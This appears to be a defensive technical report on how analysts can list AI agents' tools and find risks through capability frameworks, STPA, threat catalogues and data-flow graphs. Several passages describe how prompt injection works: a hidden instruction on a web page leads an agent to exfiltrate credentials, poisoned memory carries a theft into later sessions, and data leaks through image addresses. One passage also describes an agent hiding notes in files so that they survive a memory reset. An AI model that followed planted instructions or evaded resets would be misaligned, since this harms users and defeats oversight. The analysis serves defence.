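Bühler and colleagues used language models for more of the task. One model read the code and documentation of each MCP server five times and listed the permissions it needed, and a second model merged the five lists. The team did this for 296 popular servers and sent the merged lists for 96 of them to the developers. The developers who replied judged 80.9 per cent of the lists correct without changes, but these servers were popular and probably better documented than most. The replies are also better evidence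 of what a server is supposed to do than of behaviour its developer overlooked or concealed.

The published recall of Shi and colleagues' checker is probably too high for ordinary use, so an analyst needs to adjust it before relying on it. They examined 400 of the checker's results by hand and calculated a precision of 96.0 per cent and a recall of 97.5 per cent. Half of that sample consisted of tools the checker had flagged, but it flagged only 11.2 per cent of all the tools with descriptions. Five of the 200 unflagged tools in the sample had mismatches. At that rate, about 380 of the 15,123 unflagged tools in the full collection would have mismatches, and recall would be about 83 per cent, although five cases are too few for a precise estimate.

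How the analyst words the question also makes a large difference. When Shi and colleagues asked the model whether a real tool's description was consistent with its code, it caught only 47.2 per cent of the mismatches. When they asked whether the two were inconsistent, it caught all of them, but more than a fifth of its alarms were false. Their checker asks both questions and settles disagreements in a third step. Anyone who uses a language model to draft an inventory can do the same.

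### The UK study of public tools

Stein listed public MCP tools in a similar way to find out what agents can do and how that is changing. He searched GitHub for projects with at least one star that mentioned "mcp server", and added servers from Smithery, a public registry, and from two well-known lists. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked that each was a real server, and Stein kept only those with clearly described tools. This reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

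The same model sorted the tools into three classes. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it or make plans, and action tools change something outside the agent. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning classified samples and agreed with the model 81 per cent of the time. The classes correspond roughly to the "data read" and "state changed" fields of an inventory, but they don't show what leaves the system. For example, Stein counts internet search as perception, although a query sends text out.

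He describes each tool by five attributes:

- Direct impact: whether it perceives, reasons or acts.
- Generality: whether it works in a restricted setting, such as one company's service, or an open one, such as the whole web.
- Task domain: the kind of work it supports, and how much is at stake in that work.
- Geography: where people use it.
- AI co-authorship: whether an AI coding agent helped to write it.

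Stein estimated usage from download counts on NPM and PyPI, two registries from which programmers install software. Action tools rose from 27 per cent of this usage in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. They made up only 36 per cent of the tools published, so their high share of usage reflects the popularity of particular servers. Much of the rise came from tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools, the hardest kind to describe in an inventory, were 14 per cent of those published but 45 per cent of downloads over the period.

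Software development and other IT work accounted for 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of server downloads. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work. Finance was an exception, and the number of servers that could handle payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. About half of the downloads with a known location came from the United States. The geographical figures are uncertain because the paper gives the American share as both 50 and 57 per cent and the Chinese share as both 5 and 11 per cent. They also come only from PyPI, whose users are mainly Western.

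The share of new servers made with AI help rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent in February 2026. Stein detected AI help by looking for traces in each project's history, such as a coding agent's name in the list of co-authors. Code copied from a chatbot leaves no such trace, so the true share may be higher. The increase matters for inventories because coding agents can add tools faster than people can review them.

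The usage figures have a more basic limit because they are based on downloads, which count installations rather than calls to a tool. A developer who installs a server on 100 new machines can add 100 downloads, while an agent that calls an installed tool 10,000 times adds none. Stein also had to count each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so someone who installs a file server only to read documents adds to the count for its editing tools. The rise from 27 to 65 per cent therefore shows that installations shifted towards servers that offer actions, but not that 65 per cent of agents' calls were actions.

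Download data existed for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and 13 servers accounted for 79.3 per cent of all NPM downloads. Misclassifying one of those 13 could noticeably shift the overall percentages.

Stein took the tools from the projects' own documentation, so his list has the same weakness as any list of declared definitions. He also recorded each server only once, so the list misses later changes. The total is a lower bound on what agents can do, because organisations also build private tools that aren't in public registries, and only people with access to those organisations' systems can list them.

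## Deriving risks from each listed action

The inventory shows what the supplier assistant could do, such as sending any stored file to any address, but not which actions could cause harm or when. An analyst can work that out in three ways. A capability framework sorts actions into broad kinds and supplies a ready-made list of risks for each kind, which suits an organisation with many agents to assess and little time for each. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst takes one action at a time and works out when it would be dangerous. This is slow, so it suits the few actions whose worst results are serious. A threat catalogue lists known attacks and is useful for any agent that reads material from outsiders.

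### GovTech Singapore's framework

The Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework comes from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. Singapore's national framework for agents refers readers to it for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*. Khoo, Foo and Lee, in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, list 20 elements from which a risk can arise:

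- **Four components:** the language model, its instructions, its tools and its memory.
- **Three design elements:** the arrangement of agents, their roles and access controls, and the monitoring of what they do.
- **Three cognitive capabilities:** planning, delegating to other agents, and choosing between tools.
- **Seven interaction capabilities:** conversation, handling images, sound and video, official communication, business transactions, internet and search access, computer use, and other programmatic interfaces.
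- **Three operational capabilities:** running code, managing files and data, and managing systems.

An element can fail in three ways. The agent may perform badly or pursue the wrong aim (agent failure), an outsider may trick it (external manipulation), or something it relies on may break or be inadequate (tool or resource malfunction).

The result falls into one or more of nine categories, which Khoo and colleagues call hazards. Four concern security: data, applications, infrastructure and networks, and identity and access. The other five concern safety: crime and weapons of mass destruction, discriminatory or hateful content, other inappropriate content, harm to users, and the spread of wrong information. (In STPA, "hazard" means a dangerous state that comes before the harm.)

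Each risk needs an element, a failure mode and a hazard category, so the full grid has

20 × 3 × 9 = 540 cells.

The 13 capabilities account for 351 of these cells, and the components and design elements for the other 189. There are far fewer separate risks, because one risk can fill several cells. For example, "overwriting or deleting database tables or files", which belongs to the file and data capability, fills four cells because it can result from agent failure or external manipulation and can damage data or applications. Prompt injection through a malicious website can lead to all nine kinds of hazard.

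Khoo and colleagues reduce the grid in three steps. They discard combinations that make no sense, such as a tool malfunction in the instructions. They then suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. Finally, the organisation scores each remaining risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, and drops those below thresholds it has set.

Two hypothetical agents illustrate the method. "Researcher", which searches the web and writes reports, has three capabilities and 38 applicable risks in GovTech's draft risk register, the list of identified risks with their sources and controls. With thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, ten risks remain, and 17 controls address them. "Vibe Coder", which builds and deploys simple web applications for people who can't program, has seven capabilities and 48 applicable risks, of which 25 remain after the company lowers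 the likelihood threshold to 3.

A short calculation shows how many of these risks depend on the agent's capabilities. Khoo and colleagues write that Vibe Coder has double Researcher's capability risks. Let *c* be Researcher's capability risks and *b* the risks from components and design, which apply to both agents:

*b* + *c* = 38 and *b* + 2*c* = 48, so *c* = 10 and *b* = 28

If "double" is exact, 28 of the risks on each list would appear on any agent's list. The project's website, GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, calls these baseline risks. They give every agent the same minimum check, but they also make most of each list generic.

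The pruning can also remove real risks. Requiring published support excludes failures that nobody has reported, probably including many specific to a company's own tools. If a risk has to meet both of Researcher's thresholds, a catastrophic risk with a likelihood of 3 would be removed. An analyst should list the removed risks separately, with the reason for each removal, so that a reviewer can restore them.

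### Capabilities compared with individual tools

Khoo and colleagues argue that capabilities are a better unit of analysis than tools. Several tools can do the same job, such as the four web-search services they name. One tool can also do several jobs. GitHub's MCP server, for example, both reads proposed code changes and commits code. Separate rules for every tool would be inconsistent and soon out of date. They also argue that people without technical training find risks tied to actions easier to understand, and that an organisation can apply stricter rules to agents with more capabilities.

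The number of tools supports the argument, since nobody could maintain separate rules for the 177,436 public tools that Stein counted. The argument also works well for the four search services. They all bring strangers' text into the prompt, so a company can replace one with another and keep the same list of risks.

It works less well where actions with the same label have different effects:

| Capability | Two actions it covers | What the label hides |
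|---|---|---|
| File and data management | Reading a price list; overwriting a customer database | Whether anything changes, and who can undo it |
| Internet and search access | Querying one search company; opening any web address | Who receives the outgoing data |
| Other programmatic interfaces | Fetching a figure from a cloud service; pushing code to a shared repository | Whether the action affects other people's work |
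| Business transactions | Reserving a table; paying an invoice | How much money is at stake |

Some of the framework's controls depend on these differences. To reduce prompt injection from websites, Khoo and colleagues recommend structured search services over collecting text directly from web pages. An analyst who recorded only "internet and search access" couldn't tell whether an agent already followed this advice.

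The definitions also mix what an agent can do with how much approval it needs. Khoo and colleagues define a capability as something the system can do autonomously, and they limit official communication to messages published without human oversight. Taken literally, this definition means that an agent whose manager approves every message lacks the capability, so the analyst would leave the risks of official communication off the list. The analyst should still list the capability and record the approval as a control, as with any action that needs approval.

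Assigning a capability can take judgement too. If the supplier assistant emails the company's lawyer, one analyst might call that official communication and another might class the mail server as a programmatic interface. They would then start from different lists of risks.

Capabilities therefore work best as an index for finding possible risks, which the analyst then judges using the inventory entry. For the supplier assistant, "file and data management" points to the risk of deleted files, and the inventory entry shows that the IT team can restore them within 30 days.

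### The four stages of STPA

ARC's failure modes classify a risk by its cause. "Agent failure" covers both sending a message that should not go out and failing to send one that should. Nothing in the grid prompts the analyst to consider omissions, whereas STPA includes a question about them.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed STPA, and engineers use it in aviation, rail and the car industry. It starts from the assumption that parts which all work as designed can still cause an accident through the way they interact. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applies its four stages to an AI agent:

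1. Identify the losses that the people affected want to avoid, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what directs each process and what feedback returns.
3. For each control action, meaning a command that changes or directs a process, identify the circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out the loss scenarios, which explain how the unsafe action could come about.

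Suppose that a programming agent can deploy code changes to an online shop. The company's losses might be "customers' data is lost or stolen" and "the shop loses sales". The analyst could then identify three hazards:

- **H1:** the live site runs code that corrupts customer records.
- **H2:** the live site can't take orders.
- **H3:** the live site runs code with a publicly known security hole.

All three are states of the system. "The agent misreads a test result" is a possible cause, so it belongs in the fourth stage. The analyst reverses each hazard to get a safety constraint. For example, H1 becomes "the live site must not run code that corrupts customer records".

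In the control structure, a manager gives the agent a task. The agent sends the command "deploy a code change" to a deployment service, which updates the site. The agent then receives test results and the service's status messages. A diagram of this structure may reveal missing feedback. If the site's error count goes only to the manager, the agent can't tell that its change has stopped customers from placing orders.

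### Four questions about deploying a code change

In the third stage, the analyst asks four questions about the command:

| Could it cause a hazard if the agent... | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| does not give it? | The agent doesn't deploy a tested repair after details of the security hole become public | H3 |
| gives it? | The agent deploys a change that writes new orders over existing customer records | H1 |
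| gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order? | The agent deploys code that needs a new database column before the column exists | H2 |
| stops it too soon or continues it too long? | The agent halts a gradual release halfway, and the old and new versions save records in incompatible forms | H1 |

Each entry includes the context that makes the action unsafe, because an entry like "the agent deploys bad code" would be too vague to turn into a testable rule. The third row becomes the rule "the agent must not deploy code until the database has every column the code needs", which the deployment service can check automatically.

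None of the four cases needs an attacker or a broken part. An analyst who considers only what the agent does could easily miss the first, because leaving the site alone looks like the cautious choice.

The fourth question applies only to actions that take time. If the deployment service replaces the whole site at once, the analyst writes "not applicable" and gives that reason, because the company might introduce gradual releases later.

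The fourth stage explains how each unsafe action could happen. In the third row, the agent might give the command too early because the database service replied "accepted" and the agent treated this as "finished". The agent could also give both commands in the right order, but the deployment service might finish before the database service has added the column. A clearer status message would help with the first cause, but the second would remain even with a perfect model because the agent made no mistake.

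### What STPA finds and what it costs

The number of entries grows quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small system with five components and 20 control actions. Asking four questions about each action can produce 80 unsafe control actions, and considering four types of scenario for each of those can produce 320 loss scenarios. At ten minutes each, the scenarios alone would take about 53 hours.

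Raeisdanaei and colleagues write that the number of scenarios can grow exponentially, but in their example each control action adds 16, so a system with 40 control actions would have 640. The real total can be lower, because some questions don't apply, or higher, because one question can have several answers.

Mylius tested the method on a hypothetical research agent inside an AI company, with the theft of the company's code as the loss. He compared the result with an earlier sketch of a safety argument for the same scenario. STPA made several causes explicit that the sketch had not addressed in detail:

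- A software bug could leave the agent's memory intact after a reset, and nothing would check that the reset had worked.
- The agent could make small changes to files it was allowed to edit and use them as notes that survived the reset.
- Security staff could detect a theft but lack the authority to stop the agent during an urgent project.

The second cause shows what STPA adds to an inventory. An inventory would list "write file" as a permitted action, but the analyst may not realise that the agent could use the file as memory. The third cause lies in the company's organisation, so an analyst who looked only at the agent's software would miss it.

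This is limited evidence that STPA finds more than other methods. Mylius acknowledges that the earlier sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and that other systematic methods might find the same causes. He developed scenarios for only four unsafe actions, chosen as illustrations. No second team spent as much time analysing the scenario without STPA, so part of the benefit may come from the extra time.

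To illustrate the effort involved, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That estimate relies on hindsight, and the pilot did not concern AI agents, but the pilot suggests that a small team can get useful results.

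An analyst with less time can choose one loss and ask only whether each control action could lead to it. For the online shop, that might mean examining every way to lose customer data before considering lost sales. The analyst still needs the full control structure, because a command that seems unrelated to customer data may affect it through another part of the system.

### Matching threat catalogues to phases

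OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance for software developers, released its white paper *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* in 2025. Khoo and colleagues group it with other frameworks that use threat modelling, a structured search for ways to attack a system. These frameworks help find threats such as data poisoning and the impersonation of agents, but Khoo and colleagues consider them highly complex for developers without security training.

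The task is more manageable if the analyst matches each threat to the phases of the control loop, asking where the attacker's material could enter and where the agent could then do damage. The table does this for the supplier assistant and four common threats. One is memory poisoning, which *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) includes among the systemic risks of agents.

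| Threat | Where it enters | Where the agent does damage | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection on a web page | Read web pages | Save notes and send email; reply | Yes |
| Memory poisoning | Read web pages, then load notes in a later session | Save notes and send email; reply | Yes |
| Data poisoning, such as a false price in a stored file | Load notes and files | Reply, with a wrong comparison | Yes, if an attacker can change the file |
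| A hostile program posing as a trusted agent | No phase | No phase | No, while the assistant receives no messages from other agents |

The last row needs a written reason because the company might connect a second agent later. A threat with an entry point but no place to do damage is worth rechecking, since the inventory may be missing an outward channel.

A catalogue helps analysts find known attacks because attackers can use the same method against many systems. A report of hidden instructions on one company's web page is relevant to every organisation whose agents read web pages. A catalogue can also describe tricks that an analyst would be unlikely to think of, such as putting stolen data in the address of an image.

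Ordinary mistakes depend more on local details. Suppose the company's address book contains two people named Smith, one at the law firm and one at a competing supplier. The assistant could send a contract to the wrong one with no attacker involved. No general catalogue could include that detail, but an analyst might find it by asking when "send an email" would be dangerous. A list of attacks is also unlikely to prompt the analyst to consider that the programming agent might fail to deploy a repair.

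Some catalogues do include accidents. For instance, GovTech's register covers agents that overwhelm a database with repeated or inefficient queries. But automated threat modelling, like a list of attacks, can leave accidents out. *ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025) found only one other open-source tool for assessing the risks of agents, Agent-Wiz, and reported that Agent-Wiz doesn't cover safety risks.

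A catalogue's age matters too. Lazer and colleagues argue that most current security controls assume AI systems that run briefly, have a narrow task or work under close human supervision. A catalogue based on the same assumptions could omit attacks that use an instruction kept in memory for days. If no entry matches a phase, the analyst can conclude only that the catalogue lists no attack for it.

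### Language models as assistants in hazard analysis

STPA requires asking the same questions hundreds of times, so several teams have used language models to draft the answers. The models easily produce long lists, but the studies provide much less evidence about what those lists omit.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to analyse a chatbot that recommends walking trails. They identified 20 groups of people or organisations with an interest in the chatbot, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards. Finding the hazards took the model a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The model then merged the hazards into 50, with a person supervising the level of detail.

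The researchers designed safeguards for only three of the 50 hazards and examined one control action in detail. The model made the list quick to write, but people still had to decide what mattered. Hong and colleagues warn that developers may rely too heavily on the model, and that those without safety training may produce a superficial analysis.

Some of the merged entries show why a person has to check them. One combines trails in ecologically sensitive areas, which endanger wildlife, with trails in hazardous conditions, which endanger walkers, although the two need different safeguards. Another is the lack of a central dashboard, which is a missing safeguard rather than a dangerous state in itself.

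Raeisdanaei and colleagues measured the quality of a model's answers. They gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's wheel-braking system, lists of losses and hazards, and some example answers, then asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA classified the results:

| Output | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
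| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The score for loss scenarios is too generous. The list of hazards included examples from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those hazards. One described a satellite failing to collect scientific data because of a communication error. The annotators rated all 22 as correct and useful, although the researchers' definition of "incorrect" covered answers unrelated to the system or its environment. Rejecting all 22 would leave 27 useful scenarios, or 54 per cent.

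The test also used a published textbook example, which the model may have seen in training. It counted how many of the model's answers were acceptable, but not how many dangers the model missed. Earlier studies that Raeisdanaei and colleagues summarise had less favourable results. Diemert and Weber found that less than half of a model's answers were correct, and in a second study, about half were.

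Software can make the analysis more systematic by setting which questions the model has to answer. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that creates a blank entry for every combination of control action and STPA question. The model has to fill each entry with an unsafe action or a reason the question doesn't apply, so it can't silently skip a question.

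However, the tool can create entries only for control actions in the control structure, which the model drafts. When Tetteh and colleagues ran five models on a car's emergency brake, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing system, the average number of unsafe actions listed per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. A longer list may contain more repetition, so these counts don't show which analysis was better, but they do show that analyses can cover every question without being equally thorough.

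Detailed instructions improved the models' behaviour in a separate test. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke errors, such as invented citations or missing STPA questions. Adding 21 specific rules for hazard analysis raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest raised it only to 1.05. The team wrote both the rules and the test requests, so an independent test might find a smaller improvement.

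The team reports that one of its early results did not replicate. In the first experiment, the tool covered all eight of the team's rules for governing AI safety tools only when it received the fullest instructions. In a repeat with fixed settings, it covered six with no instructions and three with the full set. This is a reason to run a model more than once before concluding that a new prompt has improved its hazard analysis.

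GovTech's assistant, ARCvisor, uses a language model to read an agent's description or code and propose which ARC capabilities apply. The risks then come from a fixed register rather than from the model, and another model scores their impact and likelihood. The user can correct each step.

In a small pilot inside GovTech, participants rated the assistant's accuracy 4.4 out of 5 on average, and all said it cut the time by more than half. Foo and colleagues don't state how many people took part. They asked whether the assistant had found all the "intuitively obvious" risks, which is a weak test because analysts most need help with the risks that aren't obvious.

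One participant found that ARCvisor had missed a capability. Such an omission can have a large effect because the register supplies risks only for the capabilities that the model or the user has selected. If both miss "business transactions", every risk specific to payments will be absent, but the remaining entries may still look complete.

A reviewer should check the following points in any analysis that a language model has drafted:

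- **Missing actions:** Compare the control actions or capabilities with the inventory before reading the risks, since errors here remove whole groups of entries.
- **Other systems:** Reject scenarios that involve equipment, data or people that the system doesn't have.
- **Invented authority:** Look up every safety standard that the model cites. Tetteh and colleagues warn that models cite standards that don't apply or don't exist.
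- **Untestable rules:** Replace constraints such as "the system should be safe" with conditions that someone can check.
- **False "not applicable" entries:** Read the reason for each one. In the tests by Tetteh and colleagues, one model's answers broke off in eight places, and the tool recorded all eight as "not applicable".

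## Finding risks that arise from combinations of actions

Opening a web page, reading a contract and sending an email are all part of the supplier assistant's job, and an analyst who judged each action separately could reasonably approve all three. Together they let a stranger steal the contract, because the web page can contain an instruction to read the contract from the file store and email it outside the company. Actions combine like this when one supplies something that another lacks, which is usually data but can also be authority. Reading a settings file does no harm by itself, but the file may contain a password that another of the agent's tools accepts.

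### Willison's three conditions

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes the best-known dangerous combination. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images could reach the model;
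- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

This kind of theft needs all three. If the supplier assistant had no access to contracts or other private files, an attacker could mislead it but would gain nothing worth stealing. If it read only text written by the company's own staff, an outsider could not give it the instruction. If nothing could leave the system, the assistant might collect the contracts in a file, but the attacker would never receive them.

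Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated such thefts, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the outward channel. This fix requires a vendor that controls the whole product. Users who connect tools from several makers have no such vendor, and Willison advises them to avoid the combination altogether.

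The three conditions apply to the agent as a whole, whether one tool meets them all or several meet them together. GitHub's MCP server meets all three by itself because it reads public issues that anyone can file, reads private code, and creates pull requests (proposed code changes) that can expose that code. In another case that Willison reports, several parts of Google's Antigravity, a programming environment, met the conditions together. PromptArmor hid an instruction in one-pixel type on a web page that offered a programming guide. Google's Gemini model read the page, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and used a browser subagent to send them to a malicious site.

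The conditions can also be spread over time, as with Monday's web page and Thursday's contract. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, describes such delays as a recurring feature. An analyst should therefore check for the three conditions across all sessions that share a memory.

### Harms outside the three conditions

An agent that doesn't meet all of Willison's conditions can still do serious damage. Suppose the supplier assistant can't send anything outside the company but can edit the stored price comparison. A hidden instruction on one supplier's page could make it raise a competitor's price in that file. The company may then choose the wrong supplier, even though no private data has leaked. This harm requires only untrusted content and permission to change records. Untrusted content could also cause harm through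 a tool that spends money or runs code.

An agent can disclose private data even when there is no attacker. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked an agent to email the date and amount of a payment to an auditing service. The agent read the whole transaction record and also sent the card number and security code. It had private data and a way to send it out, and nobody had planted an instruction. Willison's conditions are a good quick test for one kind of theft, but finding other harmful combinations requires a more general method.

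### The number of possible sequences

The obvious method is to list every sequence of actions and examine each one. If an agent has *n* kinds of action and can take up to *k* steps, the number of possible sequences is

*N* = *n* + *n*² + … + *n*ᵏ = Σ *n*ⁱ, for *i* from 1 to *k*

because each step can be any of the *n* actions, whatever came before it. One of the agents that Lin and colleagues built, for software development, has 36 functions. With up to five steps, it has 62,193,780 possible sequences. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need about 118 years without a break, and allowing a sixth step would multiply the total by about 36.

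These figures count only function names. If each function could be called with just ten meaningfully different sets of arguments, there would be 360 actions and about six trillion sequences of up to five steps. Many sequences would be impossible or pointless, but the analyst would have to look at them to find out which.

Stopping at two steps leaves 1,332 sequences, which would take about three working days to review at a minute each. That limit would miss the attack through the assistant's memory, which takes at least four actions: opening the page, saving the note, reading the contract and sending the email.

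### Drawing a graph of data and authority

A graph avoids most of this work because it records each connection once, however many sequences use it. The analyst can build one from the inventory in five steps:

1. **Draw the nodes.** Add one for each item that can supply, hold or receive data, and one for the model's context, meaning all the text it is working from. Split a tool that does several things, such as the GitHub server, into its separate operations.
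2. **Draw the arrows.** Connect two nodes wherever data can pass from one to the other, and write the credential beside the arrow. If a node contains a password or token, draw an arrow from it to every action that the credential permits, since this is how authority spreads.
3. **Mark the ends.** Mark the sources that outsiders can write to and, in a different colour, those that hold private data. Then mark the sensitive actions, which send data out, change records, spend money or run code.
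4. **Follow the paths.** Start at each marked source and write down every route that reaches a sensitive action.
5. **Cut or guard each harmful path.** A cut removes a node or an arrow. A guard leaves the path in place and checks what passes along it. Afterwards, repeat step 4 on the changed graph.

For the supplier assistant, the results might include these four paths:

| Path | Possible harm | Cut or guard |
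|---|---|---|
| Web page → context → email | An outsider has a contract sent out | Allow only approved recipients |
| Web page → context → memory → context → email | The same theft happens in a later session | Save no notes in sessions that open web pages |
| Contract → context → search query | The search company learns a confidential price | Search only in sessions without contracts |
| Web page → context → stored files | An outsider alters the price comparison | Let the assistant create files but not change them |

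In such a graph, Willison's condition is met when an untrusted source and a private source both lead to the same context and an outward channel leads away from it. Step 3 needs two colours because the third path starts from private data alone.

The search needs to be repeated after each change because closing one channel may leave another open. If the company restricts email to approved recipients, the second search should still find the path from the contract to an image link in the assistant's reply. According to Willison, a tool could carry data out in almost limitless ways, so keeping contracts out of any session that opens web pages may be easier than blocking every channel.

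Some guards withstand repeated attacks better than others. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, with good reason. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Repeated attempts don't weaken a list of approved recipients, as long as the harness enforces it and the agent can't edit it.

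The graph misses harm that depends on the order or number of actions, such as deploying code before the database is ready for it, because no dangerous data moves between the two actions. To find such harm, the analyst still needs to ask STPA's question about timing.

### Taint tracing

Software can carry out step 4 by taint tracing. It labels data from a marked source, for example as "untrusted" or "private", copies the label to everything derived from that data, and raises an alarm if labelled data reaches a sensitive action. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore recommends taint tracing in its addendum on securing agentic AI, whose measures are voluntary. The agency announced the release of the final addendum on 17 June 2026, after a public consultation in 2025, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

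One form of taint tracing is static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) presents MCP-BiFlow, which traces data through an MCP server in two directions, from the agent's request to a sensitive operation and from internal or outside content to the text the server returns. In the supplier case, data flowing in the second direction could bring an instruction from a stranger's web page into the model's context. Many servers send all requests through one general handler, so MCP-BiFlow first works out which code belongs to which tool. Otherwise it would spread labels through code that a given tool never uses.

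*VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes a tool that traces the arguments of each MCP call to operations such as running a command or opening a file. It accounts for code that makes an argument safe, for example by checking a web address before the server opens it. It then links each suspicious code path to the MCP tool that an attacker would have to call, and uses this to build a test attack. This helps an analyst tell real weaknesses from code that only looks suspicious.

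Both methods are limited to the code of one server. In the supplier assistant, however, the dangerous connection runs from the browser's output through the model to the email tool, and it does not appear in any code. An analyst has to infer it from what the tools accept and return, or observe it in a running agent.

### Dangerous paths and false alarms in tests

AgentRaft compares the output type of each function with the input type of every other function, then uses a language model to select the compatible pairs that make sense and builds a graph of possible calls from them. For every non-looping path from a function that reads user data to one that sends data to a third party, it writes requests intended to make the agent take that path. While the agent runs, AgentRaft labels the data that the user didn't ask to send and checks whether it reaches a third party. Three language models then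 vote on whether the recipient needed each item.

Lin and colleagues collected 6,675 tools from a public MCP marketplace to see which kinds of work were common, but they ran the tests on four GPT-5.1 agents of their own, with 121 functions in total. For the software-development agent, the graph reduced the 62 million sequences of up to five steps to 233 paths worth testing.

The four agents had 608 paths, and 347 of them (57 per cent) led to unnecessary disclosure. AgentRaft tried five requests on each path and counted the path as leading to disclosure even if only some of the five caused one. Of the 3,035 individual requests, 38 per cent caused a disclosure, which is the better guide to how often a run goes wrong. AgentRaft wrote the requests to exercise these paths, so neither rate estimates how often agents disclose data in ordinary use.

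AgentRaft drew 312 connections in its graph, 11 of which were false, and it missed 20 real ones. A false connection wastes a few tests, but a missing one can remove every path that depends on it.

The other errors came from the vote. Lin and colleagues checked 400 requests by hand and found that the three models had flagged 634 items as unnecessary disclosures, 16 of them wrongly, and had missed 11. Of the 94 necessary items in the office agent's part of this sample, the vote wrongly flagged four, while a single model in the same role wrongly flagged 32 to 42, depending on the model. AgentRaft had already reported a disclosure in all 400 requests, so the check doesn't show how many disclosures it missed in other requests.

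*MCPHunt* (2026) tested five models in agents that used several MCP servers at once. The agents moved data between servers in violation of the test's policy at rates of 11.5 to 41.3 per cent, depending on the model. The type of mechanism that moved the data explained more of the variation than the choice of model, so there is good reason to map the routes before looking for a better model. Extra instructions in the prompt reduced the rate to as little as 0.3 per cent, but their effect varied between models. A guard based on taint tracing also lowered the rate in a pilot with one model.

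Code analysis can also find such paths in real agents, as ACaM's 123 confirmed paths show. However, that result covers only ACaM's most serious reports and doesn't include a false-alarm rate for the rest.

### How labels spread through the model

The hardest part of the graph to trace is the model itself. In ordinary code, an analyst can see that a total depends on a price and a quantity and on nothing else. A language model works from its whole context, and any part of that text may affect any part of the answer. A cautious analysis therefore gives the model's output the combined labels of everything it read. With *L* for a label and ⊔ for the operation that combines labels into one at least as strict as each of them, the rule is

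*L*(output) = *L*(input₁) ⊔ *L*(input₂) ⊔ … ⊔ *L*(inputₘ)

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) uses this rule in its basic design and describes it as sound, meaning that it never misses a real flow, but possibly too conservative. The rule raises many false alarms. Once the supplier assistant has opened one web page, the harness keeps that page in the prompt, so the label stays and every later email, note and search in that conversation is tainted, even an email that only confirms a meeting.

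Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, call this effect label creep. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), every piece of data ends up with the label "everything", and the labels no longer help to tell safe actions from dangerous ones. The company would then have to block almost every email or have a person approve it.

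The cautious rule's error rate depends on how many calls the data passes through. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied programs from 2,103 families of open-source projects that insert values, such as a user's question or a document, into a prompt. Between 12 and 14 per cent of those values did not reach the model's output, so for a single call the rule was right about more than 85 per cent of them.

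The errors build up when one output becomes the next input. Suppose each call receives only the previous call's output and passes on a given piece of data with probability 0.87, independently of the other calls. After ten calls, the data remains with probability 0.87¹⁰, or about 0.25, but the label always remains, so about three-quarters of such labels would be false alarms.

### Separated contexts

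One way to address label creep is to split what the model reads across separate contexts. The supplier assistant could have two, one that opens web pages and another that holds the contracts and the email tool. A hidden instruction on a page could then affect the second context only through whatever the first passes to it.

Gregory and colleagues measured the effect of such divisions in a simulation that used no language model. They generated 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls, shared the calls among several agents with separate contexts, and spread labels by the cautious rule. Their measure of lost usefulness was

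loss = tool calls that introduce or run under a high-sensitivity label ÷ all tool calls

The measure counts actions, such as these calls, that a strict policy might block. It is less informative about how many tasks would fail in practice.

Increasing the number of contexts from five to 20 reduced the loss. Grouping the sensitive tools in a few contexts instead of scattering them at random also reduced it. For the supplier assistant, this would favour keeping the contracts, address book and mail account in one context and leaving the others without private data.

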